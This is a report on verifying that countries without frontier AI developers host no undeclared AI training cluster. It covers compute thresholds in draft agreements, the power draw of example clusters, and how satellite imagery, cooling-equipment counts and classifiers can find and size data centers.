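# Verifying that low-capability states host no undeclared frontier AI training cluster

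## What must be shown absent, and from which states?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Developers train them in runs that occupy thousands of specialized chips for months. Several groups have proposed international agreements that would cap the size of these runs or put them under supervision, but none is in force. Parties to such an agreement would need a way to verify that the others were complying. Most countries have no frontier AI company and no large AI data center, so they would declare no training clusters, and someone would have to verify that they had none.

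Small players matter because a limit that binds only the well-known ones lets the work move elsewhere. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a halt has to cover every country. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. They expect a pact between the United States and China alone to fail within a couple of years, once the next-closest actor catches up. A much milder agreement would have the same gap, so the problem does not depend on their view of the danger.

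Inspectors could draw on satellite images, electricity data, trade records, the accounts of chip suppliers, human sources and visits to suspect sites. How useful these are depends on the size of the cluster they are looking for.

### Accelerators, FLOP and clusters

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI training, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU. Training repeatedly makes small adjustments to a model's internal numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, in response to examples. Each round of adjustment takes a vast number of additions and multiplications, each of which is called a FLOP (floating-point operation). The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, while the speed of a chip or group of chips is measured in FLOP per second. Some proposed agreements limit both.

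Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent, named after an Nvidia accelerator. Scher and colleagues define it as 989 trillion FLOP per second in a 16-bit number format, or about 10^15. No chip sustains its top speed in training, because it spends part of the time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Utilization is the share of top speed that goes into useful training arithmetic. Scher and colleagues assume 50% and call their assumptions realistic but optimistic; 40% is more cautious. At 40%, one H100 would need about 7,900 years to perform 10^26 FLOP.

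Developers divide a training run among many accelerators. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, notes that frontier development tends to take several months. Developers probably wouldn't wait much longer, because chips and methods keep improving. The size of a run and the time allowed for it determine how many chips it needs. For example, 10^26 FLOP in 100 days takes about 29,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilization. The chips also have to exchange intermediate results at nearly every step, so developers have housed them together on fast internal networks, though newer methods of spreading a run over many sites may make this less necessary.

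A frontier training cluster is a set of connected accelerators with enough computing power to train a model near the most capable of its time. According to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the computing behind AI, the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. As of mid-2026, Epoch listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at roughly 5×10^26 FLOP. Developers publish few such figures, and larger runs have very likely taken place.

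Proposals for verification focus on computing power, rather than data or algorithms, because of all this hardware. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* summarizes the argument. Frontier AI requires computing power, and large amounts of it are physically conspicuous. Governments can withhold chips from a buyer, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. Chips can also be counted, and about 90% of the most advanced ones come from a single manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan. Computing power is conspicuous only at scale, however, so a campus of 100,000 chips would stand out but a rack of 16 would not.

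### Checking a declared site and searching for an undeclared one

Baker and colleagues start from a system in which anyone who owns or uses large amounts of AI computing power reports it confidentially to a verifier. The verifier must check that the declared uses are genuine and within the rules, and that the declarations leave nothing out. An operator may omit a job run on a cluster the verifier knows about, or there may be a whole cluster the verifier does not know about. Ruling out the first kind of omission is subgoal 2.A, and ruling out the second is subgoal 2.B.

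Checking a known cluster and ruling out a hidden one are very different problems in practice. At a known cluster, inspectors can count the chips, meter the power, add up the computing time used by declared jobs, and ask the operator about any computing time left unexplained. A hidden cluster gives them no such starting point, and a visit that finds nothing in one building is evidence about that building only. To conclude that the country has no hidden cluster, inspectors also need the premise that their search would have found one.

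A method's detection probability is the chance that it finds a cluster of a given size within a given time, if the cluster exists. A search that finds nothing provides almost no evidence of absence if its detection probability is 5%, but a good deal if it is 95%. How confident users can then be that there is no cluster also depends on how likely one was before the search. A method can also raise a false alarm, which is a signal that looks like an undeclared cluster but has another cause. Methods that pick up fainter signals usually raise more false alarms, and each one has to be investigated.

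A state with no declared AI clusters has no known clusters to misuse, so subgoal 2.A does not apply and verification depends entirely on subgoal 2.B. Baker and colleagues divide this subgoal into two cases: a hidden cluster may stand alone, or it may sit inside a known data center that is thought to serve another purpose. Even a small country has ordinary data centers for its telephone companies, banks and ministries, and a list of their addresses does not show what hardware they contain. Baker and colleagues also observe that a rational violator will choose the least monitored route, so the whole system's detection probability is roughly that of its weakest part. Excellent monitoring of declared American and Chinese data centers would therefore not make up for a poor search elsewhere.

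Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) reach a similar conclusion by a different method in *How to Catch a GPU*. They sort the measures in eight proposed agreements by purpose: keeping monitored chips within the rules, keeping newly made chips from being diverted, or finding capacity that is already hidden. They expect finding hidden capacity to become impossible first as the relevant cluster shrinks, and it receives less attention in the proposals than the supervision of known chips.

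They add that if tracking from the factory onward caught every new chip, a search for hidden clusters would be needed only once, when the agreement began, because nothing could be added to the hidden stock afterwards. Scher and colleagues argue that this stock would still matter even if new production soon dwarfed it, because the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total.

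### Absent at what size?

A claim that a country has no undeclared cluster is meaningless without a size threshold. The MIRI draft sets a very low one. Each party must register every set of connected or co-located chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, place all of them in declared facilities within 120 days, and update the register at least every 90 days. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in the same building would qualify. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Almost no hobbyist could afford that, but a university department or a mid-sized company could. At this threshold, the claim is probably false for many countries that nobody suspects of frontier training.

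Scher and colleagues derived the figure of 16 H100s from their draft's limits on training. The draft prohibits runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring above 10^22. With 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster than 16-bit, and 50% utilization, 16 H100s take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. An unregistered group of chips could therefore reach the monitored range but would take impractically long to reach the prohibited one. They consider data centers with 100,000 chips easy to find and those with 10,000 probably fairly easy. They say it is unclear how easily data centers with 1,000 chips could be found, and that finding those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. As an alternative, they sketch a staged start, in which sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents come under the agreement in the first ten days and those above 10,000 in the following thirty.

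Other drafts set different thresholds. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four name thresholds. The proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues prohibits training above 10^25 FLOP. Those by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre prohibit it above 10^27 and require a license from 10^25. Both also limit computing speed, which converts directly into a number of chips. Miotti and colleagues would license clusters from 10^17 FLOP per second, or 100 H100-equivalents, and prohibit them above 10^19, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. Aguirre's figures are both ten times higher. Although the drafts address much the same danger, the levels at which they would begin supervision differ by a factor of more than 60. Existing laws use training thresholds too. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 attached extra duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's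 SB 53 of 2025 set its threshold at 10^26.

Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3×10^24 FLOP to train, so their prohibition would have covered it. Epoch AI estimates just under 10^25 FLOP for Meta's Llama-3 70B. Grok 4 took about 5×10^26 FLOP.

A threshold in FLOP does not by itself determine the size of a cluster, because a small cluster can reach any total if it runs for long enough. If a run must finish in 100 days at 40% utilization, 10^24 FLOP takes about 290 H100-equivalents, 10^25 about 2,900, and 10^26 about 29,000. If the run can last a year, each total takes fewer than a third as many. Baker and colleagues point out that a violator might also combine unreported use of known clusters with a hidden cluster, keeping each below the limit that applies to it. They suggest setting each of these limits at half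 of the overall one.

The largest sites now far exceed all these figures. In late November 2026, in Epoch AI's estimate, the largest AI data center by computing power was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1.11 million H100-equivalents. The largest by electrical power was Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, whose computing equipment alone could draw 1,037 MW. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months, and was 100,000 H100-equivalents as recently as September 2024. At 40% utilization, Colossus 2 could perform 10^27 FLOP in 26 days if its owner gave the whole site to one run, though Epoch AI cautions in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) that such sites do not necessarily work this way.

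Clusters of fewer than a million chips still matter. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. If an agreement aims to keep some level of capability out of reach, the smallest cluster that inspectors must be able to rule out therefore shrinks to a third of its size each year, while the largest legitimate sites keep growing. This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research on algorithms as well as training.

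### The example country and its two clusters

This report compares search methods by applying each to the same invented country. The country covers 100,000 square kilometers, about the area of Iceland, has a peak electricity demand of 600 MW, and has declared no AI data centers. Inspectors want to rule out both a large cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents and a small one of 7,000.

The two clusters' training times follow from their definitions. The large cluster has a top speed of 100,000 × 10^15 = 10^20 FLOP per second. At 40% utilization it performs 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second and reaches 10^26 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. The small cluster performs 7,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 2.8 × 10^18 FLOP per second and reaches 10^25 FLOP in about 3.6 million seconds, or 41 days. The table adds the MIRI registration threshold, also assuming 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilization. These assumptions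 are less favorable than those of Scher and colleagues, so the table gives five years where they give two.

| Cluster | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100-equivalents (registration threshold) | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| 7,000 (small example cluster) | 4 days | 41 days | 413 days |
| 100,000 (large example cluster) | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

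The large cluster could repeat a run the size of Grok 4's in under five months. It is not exceptionally large by the standards of late 2026, with about an eleventh of the computing power of Colossus 2, but it would breach every training limit in the proposals above except the two at 10^27, which it would reach in about ten months. The small cluster would need more than five years for a run like Grok 4's and is not a frontier cluster today. It is included because algorithms are improving. At a threefold improvement each year, they would make up for the 14-fold difference in size in less than two and a half years, and 7,000 chips could then do what 100,000 do now.

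A cluster's power draw is less certain than its training time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts the draw of 100,000 H100s in their servers at about 130 MW, or 1.3 kW each, based on Nvidia's data sheet. To account for cooling and other overhead, Epoch AI by default multiplies the power of the computing equipment by about 1.2 at sites of the largest cloud companies and by 1.4 elsewhere, which gives 1.6 to 1.8 kW per H100 at full load. Real sites seldom run at full load, and Epoch AI puts their average consumption at 60 to 80% of capacity. A fair working figure is therefore 1.5 kW per H100-equivalent, including cooling. On that basis, the large cluster draws 150 MW, a quarter of the example country's peak demand, and the small one draws about 10 MW, less than 2% of it.

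Newer chips can need less power per H100-equivalent. Dividing Colossus 2's 946 MW of computing equipment by its 1.11 million H100-equivalents gives 0.85 kW each, or 1.0 to 1.2 kW with overhead. A large cluster with that equipment would draw 100 to 120 MW, and a small one 7 or 8 MW. But the figure varies by chip designer. The same calculation for New Carlisle, whose owner Amazon deploys chips of its own design, gives almost 1.3 kW before cooling, no better than the H100. Both results come from dividing one estimate by another, and Epoch AI expects its power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value only about 80% of the time.

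The power needed for a given amount of computing is clearly falling. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the yearly gain in the energy efficiency of AI hardware at roughly 40%, and Scher and Thiergart use about 60%. If new chips keep to either rate, a cluster with the same computing power as the large one but hardware two years more advanced would draw between 60 and 80 MW. Clusters of a given computing power therefore become harder to find by their power use or waste heat, and the figures of 150 and 10 MW somewhat overstate how easy they are to find this way.

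### Which states count as low-capability?

The term "low-capability state" has no settled definition. A workable one is a state with no advanced chip making, no frontier AI developer and no large AI data center of its own on record. One could instead rank states by how many accelerators they host, how much spare electricity they have, or how many of their residents know how to train a large model. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide have the skills to contribute to frontier research, so the last measure might separate states quite sharply.

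The measures rank states differently. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes the United Kingdom, Germany and Japan, all traditional powers in supercomputing, as marginal in AI supercomputers. A ranking by installed accelerators would place them low, yet any of them could staff and power a training cluster far more easily than the example country could. Conversely, Malaysia has no frontier developer but hosts one of the largest AI data centers in the world.

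Any definition of a low-capability state that mentions data centers "on record" is also circular, because verification has to establish whether the record is complete. The low-capability label can reasonably guide where inspectors spend their time, and it may bear on how likely a hidden cluster was before any inspection, but it cannot count as a finding that there is none.

### Why a cluster might stand there anyway

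A national project is perhaps the least plausible explanation for an undeclared cluster in a country like the example, though it is the first that comes to mind. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, 7,000 H100s would cost about $220 million and 100,000 about $3.1 billion, excluding buildings and power supply. Many governments could afford the smaller sum, but it would be harder to find people able to train the model, and a state that had never trained a large model would be starting with an ambitious one.

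A foreign company has simpler motives. It needs electricity and floor space, and both are scarce. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, report that data center vacancies have hovered near zero for a third year and that several American states are pushing to stop or limit construction, so tenants take whatever space they can get. A country with surplus hydropower or gas could look attractive. The company might not intend to evade an agreement. It might fail to declare the cluster, or the host might fail to pass the declaration on.

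Inspectors should worry most about a foreign state that moves prohibited work abroad because they watch its own territory too closely. Baker and colleagues point out that any state hosting large amounts of AI computing power could misuse it directly or rent it to a party to the agreement. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that developers can rent data center capacity in another jurisdiction to evade checks based on where hardware is or was shipped. The foreign state would supply the money and expertise, so the host's lack of both would not prevent the project.

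Hosting on this scale is already ordinary business. In Johor Bahru, Malaysia, the data center company DayOne's Nusajaya site has 473 MW of computing equipment, the fifth-largest capacity that Epoch AI tracks. With cooling, it would use about as much electricity as the whole example country does at its peak. On the Indonesian island of Batam, the American company Oracle owns a site that had about 84,000 H100-equivalents by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's listing, not far short of the large example cluster. In Sines, Portugal, the British company Nscale had about 32,000 H100-equivalents in April 2026, with Microsoft as the user. In the United Arab Emirates, the local company G42 owns a site whose user, OpenAI, is foreign. Epoch AI expected that site to reach about 250,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026.

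None of these sites is secret; Epoch AI found them through announcements, permits and satellite images. They show that clusters of the relevant sizes do get built in countries without a frontier developer, because companies based elsewhere want them there for commercial reasons. Sines involves three countries, with the chips in Portugal, their owner in Britain and their user in the United States. The listing of owners and users does not show whether the chips there train models or only run finished ones.

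Shah and Feldman write that the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are also putting billions of dollars into new facilities across Southeast Asia, while American firms look for space in the same markets, sometimes in the same buildings. Landlords rarely advertise who their tenants are. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of customers who train AI models on their servers, but Shah and Feldman describe that effort as effectively dead. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* notes that a machine's location does not necessarily determine who uses it, since many are available remotely.

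A host government may thus know that a data center exists without knowing who uses it or for what. It could declare in good faith that it has no AI program while hosting a training cluster. Baker and colleagues would give such governments a duty to report violations on their territory, and would treat a failure to report as a possible sign of complicity. That might lead a government to look more closely at who uses its data centers, but inspectors would still have to look for the hardware itself, regardless of who owns it or where its users log in from.

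## Can satellites find a data center that nobody has announced?

Inspectors using satellite images have to find an unknown site, recognize it as a data center, and estimate how much computing power it could hold. Inspectors who can do one of these tasks may not be able to do the others. An analyst who has an address can usually tell whether a large data center is there, but inspectors in the example country would have to search 100,000 square kilometers without one. Most published work starts from a site that a company, newspaper or permit office has already named, so there is much better evidence on recognizing data centers and estimating their computing power than on finding them.

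In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) propose using satellite images to monitor data centers. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses such images routinely to evaluate what states report about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections. Wasil, Reed and colleagues think infrared images are especially promising because computing hardware gives off heat that is difficult to mask.

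### What the different images show

An image's resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers. The European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 satellites photograph most land about every five days at a resolution of 10 meters, and anyone can download the images for free. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the organization compiles its data center listings, recommends these images for spotting cleared land and new buildings. For finer detail, analysts buy images from companies such as Airbus and Vantor. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026), identifying the main parts of a data center requires a resolution of 50 centimeters. Epoch AI prefers 30 centimeters or better for counting the fans on a cooling unit.

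The example clusters would look quite different from each other at these resolutions. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a 10 MW facility fits in about 2,000 square meters. A 100 MW data center at Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, has an announced footprint of 100,000 square meters, which is five times as much ground per megawatt. At these ratios, the small cluster would occupy between 2,000 and 10,000 square meters, and the large one between 30,000 and 150,000. The table includes the smallest of these figures and a large cooling fan, 5.5 meters across.

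| Image type | Ground per pixel | Pixels covering a hall of 2,000 m² | Pixels across a 5.5 m fan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2, visible and near-infrared | 10 m | 20 | less than 1 |
| HotSat-2, thermal infrared | 3.5 m | about 160 | 1.6 |
| Commercial, visible | 50 cm | 8,000 | 11 |
| Best commercial, visible | 30 cm | about 22,000 | 18 |

Free satellite images can show inspectors that something has been built, but they need commercial images to identify it. *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers* (Janosov, 2026) tested free images on large American sites, using an index of how green each pixel is. It detected when construction began at 19 sites, and at 14 of them the loss of vegetation was substantial and stayed within the site's outline. Because the locations were already known, the result shows only that building a data center leaves a mark. A new warehouse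 or housing estate leaves one too, and in a desert there is little vegetation to lose.

Thermal infrared sensors record the heat that surfaces give off, so they also work at night. The British company SatVu launched HotSat-2, which has a resolution of 3.5 meters, on March 30, 2026. Before its camera failed, the satellite's predecessor took an image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, which Payload reproduced in *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*. According to SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*, the image shows which substations and cooling units are working. SatVu sells these images, so an independent test would be stronger evidence. The company also says that one scene covers 16 square kilometers. Imaging the whole example country once would take 6,250 scenes, so the instrument is better suited to examining a suspect site than to searching for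 one.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests also using thermal images to check whether a building stays within a narrow range of temperature all day while its surroundings warm and cool. A data center may do this because its chips run constantly, but a bitcoin mine runs constantly too, and the Rockdale image shows a bitcoin mine. In an investigation published by the Pulitzer Center, 25 years of satellite images show a heat island at the Antel data center in Pando, Uruguay. That is encouraging, since Uruguay is a small country with few such sites, but roofs and asphalt warm a former field whatever the building contains.

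Radar satellites send out microwave pulses and record the echoes, so they work through cloud and at night. Cloud obstructs the other sensors, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Nuclear safeguards security information age requires integrated approach* notes that cloud covers more than half of the globe at any time. The Federation of American Scientists lists radar only as a subject for future research on data centers. A search for construction may not need radar much. If cloud hid a site on half of all Sentinel-2 passes, and each pass were independent, the chance of a month without a clear view would be less than 2%. With cloud on 80% of passes, it would be about 26%. Both figures are too low because cloudy days come in runs, but a building site stays visible for a year or more, so in most climates cloud would delay its discovery by only weeks.

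Some satellites measure air pollution instead. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) describes how NASA's TEMPO instrument detected nitrogen oxides from the gas plant that powers SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. The plant stands about 1.5 kilometers from the data center, which could draw nearly 1 GW, more than six times as much as the large example cluster. TEMPO's pixels measure 2 by 4.5 kilometers, and a gas plant that supplies a town emits the same gases. The method might draw attention to a large power plant missing from a country's records, but it would miss a cluster that runs on hydropower.

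### Telling a data center from a warehouse

From above, the main hall of a large data center looks like a warehouse, a big building with a flat, pale roof. Analysts tell them apart by what surrounds the building. A warehouse has loading bays and trucks, while a data center has power and cooling equipment. Epoch AI relies on the combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation to identify a data center.

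Cooling equipment comes in two main forms. Cooling towers, which release heat by evaporating water, stand in rectangular clusters with large round fans on top. Air-cooled chillers are container-shaped boxes with a grid of much smaller fans, and sit on the roof or beside the hall. Backup generators, usually diesel, also look like containers, but they have no fans and stand in regular rows along the building. In the United States, a substation, which lowers the voltage of grid power, looks like an open gray lot with transformers and steel frames. If a site generates its own power with gas turbines, their round exhaust stacks may also be visible.

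Not all of these features are visible at every site. Operators in the UAE and China often put substations indoors, and water-cooled chillers are usually indoors everywhere. Amazon's standard halls have no obvious external fans, yet Epoch AI says one such data center can house tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch expects the design to become less viable as chips draw more power in less space. The Federation of American Scientists based its list of signs mostly on American sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, and it calls the signs guidelines because layouts vary so much between companies and countries.

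A data center is often easy to recognize once its address is known. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) took addresses from vendors' records and used high-resolution images to check that each point fell on a building that could plausibly be a data center. Standardized designs and campus layouts made this possible, but some images were out of date, and some addresses led to the wrong building on the right campus.

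Recognizing a 10 MW site is harder, though how much harder is debatable. Koopmanschap and Barten think one would still stand out because it would probably be a small building with cooling towers, which are economic only above 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings below about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, against 43% of larger ones. But this argument depends on the operator choosing towers. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which is far larger than either example cluster, uses air-cooled chillers. Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets also have air-cooled chillers, as Koopmanschap and Barten note when discussing 1 MW sites. Even if the operator does choose towers, 3% of a country's small commercial buildings may still be many sites to check.

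### From cooling fans to megawatts

Nearly all the electricity that enters a data center turns into heat, so the capacity of the cooling equipment limits the computing equipment inside. Epoch AI exploits this with a statistical model. From the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, it worked out how the capacity of a unit depends on its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it covers. An analyst identifies the type, counts the units, and calculates:

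*Power of computing equipment = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead*

*Power of the whole site = power of computing equipment × peak overhead*

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. The peak overhead is Epoch AI's usual factor of 1.2 or 1.4.

Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers at a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and used its model to estimate a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the site lists a cooling water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which is about 212 MW by the industry's usual conversion.

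Few sites allow a clean check of Epoch AI's model. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a unit's true capacity could be as much as twice or half what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. For real sites, the predictions were between 77% and 118% of other estimates. Epoch AI tuned the model partly on those same estimates, so it may be less accurate for new sites, and its general margin, a factor of 1.4 in 80% of cases, is the safer guide. Misidentifying the type of equipment causes larger errors. When Epoch AI mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model gave an estimate of 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

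The Federation of American Scientists also examined xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee, which had 200,000 accelerators. Epoch AI estimated from the cooling equipment that the site's capacity was roughly 200 to 500 MW, and the published capacity was 300 MW. The substations gave a closer estimate. The local utility had labeled one on a satellite image as a planned 150 MW installation, and another, unlabeled substation was about the same size. The Federation inferred that the unlabeled substation would supply another 150 MW, and the utility's later announcement confirmed this.

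A range from 200 to 500 MW may be precise enough for an inspector, even though it would be of little use to an investor. Every value in that range exceeds the 150 MW of the large example cluster, so a country that had declared nothing would need to explain the site. Precision matters more near a threshold. An estimate of 10 MW with an error factor of 1.4 could mean 7 to 14 MW, or about 5,000 to 9,000 H100-equivalents at 1.5 kW each.

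The Omaha figures also suggest that a small site may have few fans to count. Each Omaha fan served about 15 MW, so one would be enough for a site that needed 10 MW of cooling, though an operator would probably install several smaller fans, including spares. With towers like Omaha's, the large cluster would need about five.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI computing power, doubted in late 2024 that satellite images could do much to track its spread. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of their view, the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are all hard to determine from the images. Epoch AI's model has since weakened the objection about power, at least for capacity. The objection about chips still holds because satellite images don't show what is under a roof.

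### A test at Horinger

China publishes less about its data centers than the United States does, so Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a harder test. Cottier and Bye (2026) examined it for Epoch AI with commercial images in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. The buildings in the North zone have far fewer cooling towers than the others, and Cottier and Bye conclude that they are unlikely to contain powerful AI chips. Modern AI servers tend to draw more than ten times the industry average power for the same space, so they need more cooling.

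Horinger shows that the density of cooling can sometimes distinguish AI data centers from others in satellite images, especially where the two kinds of building stand side by side and share a design. Scher and Thiergart had thought that satellite images probably couldn't do this. Bitcoin mines are also densely packed, however, so heavy cooling narrows the possibilities but doesn't prove that a site is an AI data center.

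Cottier and Bye found four apparently complete buildings with dense cooling, enough for 286 MW of computing equipment. They then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image showed what appeared to be water vapor above a cooling tower. In another, some fans had colored fringes, which appear around moving objects because an imaging satellite records different colors at slightly different moments. Epoch AI's directory entry for the site, *Huawei Horinger*, also cites cars parked outside one building. By August 2026, three of the four buildings appeared to be operating.

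Estimating the site's computing power required evidence from other sources. The directory entry multiplies each building's capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use in the Horinger area, which gives 170 MW for the three operating buildings. Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei installed the chips it had been selling about four months earlier. They estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The top of that interval is almost four times the bottom, but the estimate still shows that the site is in roughly the same class as the large example cluster.

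Horinger is much weaker evidence that satellites can find an unannounced data center, because an official ceremony marked the start of land clearing in October 2023 and Huawei's own documents describe the servers. Cottier and Bye add that Epoch AI searched broadly for AI data centers in China's major hubs, where one would expect them to be, and found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

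The first building began operating in June 2025, 20 months after land clearing began. The large example cluster could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days, which is too short for inspectors to rely on detecting the run while it is under way. But a new site would probably have been visible for more than a year beforehand, which gives inspectors more time to find it.

### Why finding is the weak point

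Epoch AI learns of most sites from company announcements, news, social media and other databases, then checks images. Its listing contained an estimated 15% of the AI computing power delivered worldwide in November 2025, according to a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the figure at 44%, across 86 sites. The estimate for December 3, 2026 is 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

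The 46% figure measures how much computing power Epoch AI has listed, so it does not show that a satellite search would miss half of all clusters. Epoch AI gives priority to the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. Its coverage tripled in 13 months because the listing grew from little more than a dozen sites to 96, and satellites did not improve much in that time. The unlisted computing power may be at widely known sites that Epoch AI has not yet studied. Epoch AI does acknowledge that some data centers will be too obscure to appear in news, rumors or databases, and that the many sites below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of computing power.

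Satellite images have helped find data centers in a few cases. Epoch AI had read that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, but had no address. Its analysts searched satellite images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and matched the buildings there to an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana. In New Albany, Ohio, they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for one of Meta's. In Mississippi, however, the analysts already knew which county to search and whose buildings to expect.

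The Federation of American Scientists is more pessimistic. It concludes that satellite images are better for tracking construction at known sites than for finding unknown data centers, because even a very large hall may look too generic to identify. It studied two sites whose locations were already public and reported no others.

Its other case, the data center at Ajman, illustrates both halves of that conclusion. The builder, Khazna, announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground, and a Sentinel-2 image from the previous day shows disturbed earth within the site's outline. Khazna announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows bare ground where part of the foundation should have been, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna first promised that the site would operate by the third quarter of 2025, and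 later moved the completion of an initial phase to December 2026. According to the study, Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but anyone who relied on the company's statements would have thought construction was further along than it was.

An image of Ajman from May 2024, five months before the announcement, is more relevant to a search. It shows two fenced construction yards and some temporary storage units, which an inspector could have noticed by comparing old and new images. Nothing in the image would have suggested a data center, so the inspector would have had to list the site and keep checking it.

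The length of that list depends on the country. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) maps more than 1,000 data center facilities in China, and published estimates of the country's total capacity differ by a factor of 15. A new hall there is one of many. The example country has a peak demand of 600 MW, too little to support much heavy industry, so a list of the buildings of 30,000 square meters or more built there in a year might fit on a page. Inspectors could buy commercial images of each one for far less than images of the whole territory would cost. A purpose-built hall for the large cluster would be hard to miss, because it would cover at least 300 pixels in the free images and need a substation or power plant large enough to supply it. The smaller cluster could cover as few as 20 pixels, and a list that included buildings that small would also contain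 schools, shops and farm buildings.

So a search of the example country could succeed despite low coverage in countries full of data centers, but it could also fail. Epoch AI depends heavily on permits and local news, and a country with few data centers may publish little of either. Reporters identified Bhutan's undisclosed bitcoin mines partly from satellite images, but one success is not enough to estimate how often such searches work. A proper trial would have analysts search a whole country without hints, then compare their list with a complete list of its data centers.

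### Can software do the searching?

Software could compare images of an entire country and pass suspicious places to a human analyst. Joshua Clymer built a classifier for data centers in 2025, and Koopmanschap and Barten report its results. In the test, it recognized every site above 10 MW and missed all four below 10 MW, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The small example cluster, at about 10 MW, is at the boundary.

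Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their estimate of what satellites can detect rests on this single analysis. They do not report how many sites above 10 MW the test included. If there were 20, the true detection probability could be as low as about 86% even with a perfect score, at the usual 95% confidence level. They also give no false alarm rate, which is needed to estimate how much work the classifier would save. If it wrongly flagged 1% of buildings, analysts would have to check 20 false alarms in a country with 2,000 candidates and 2,000 in a country with 200,000.

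The Federation of American Scientists calls automated detection of data centers "primarily conceptual at present". That seems too dismissive given Clymer's result, but it is a fair description of what is ready for inspectors to use. The main difficulties it names are a lack of training images and the resemblance of data centers to other industrial buildings. Researchers have begun to address the lack of images. *Aperture* (2026) introduces a set of 800 satellite images of industrial facilities in many countries, because earlier collections mostly sorted land into coarse types such as forest and farmland. Researchers can also use the set to test whether a classifier trained in one region works in another, as it would have to in a country with no known AI data centers to learn from.

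Satellite images can already be used to search the world for other structures. *Global Renewables Watch* (2025) used high-resolution images from 2024 to map commercial solar installations and onshore wind turbines worldwide, with construction dates going back to 2017. It also describes a project that processed 550 terabytes of images, and notes that filtering out false positives takes a good deal of human labor. Data centers are harder to recognize than solar farms, whose panels lie in the open and look much the same everywhere. A classifier has to identify a data center from the equipment around the building, because the images don't show what is inside.

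### Indoors, underground and in old buildings

The search described so far relies on spotting new construction, but some clusters involve very little of it. xAI installed Colossus in a former appliance factory. An inspector checking only new buildings would have missed the hall, though later images clearly show the substations, turbines and cooling equipment xAI added around it. In 2025, photographs taken from an airplane showed 35 gas turbines at the site when xAI had permits for 15. A satellite image taken that October, after public complaints, showed 12.

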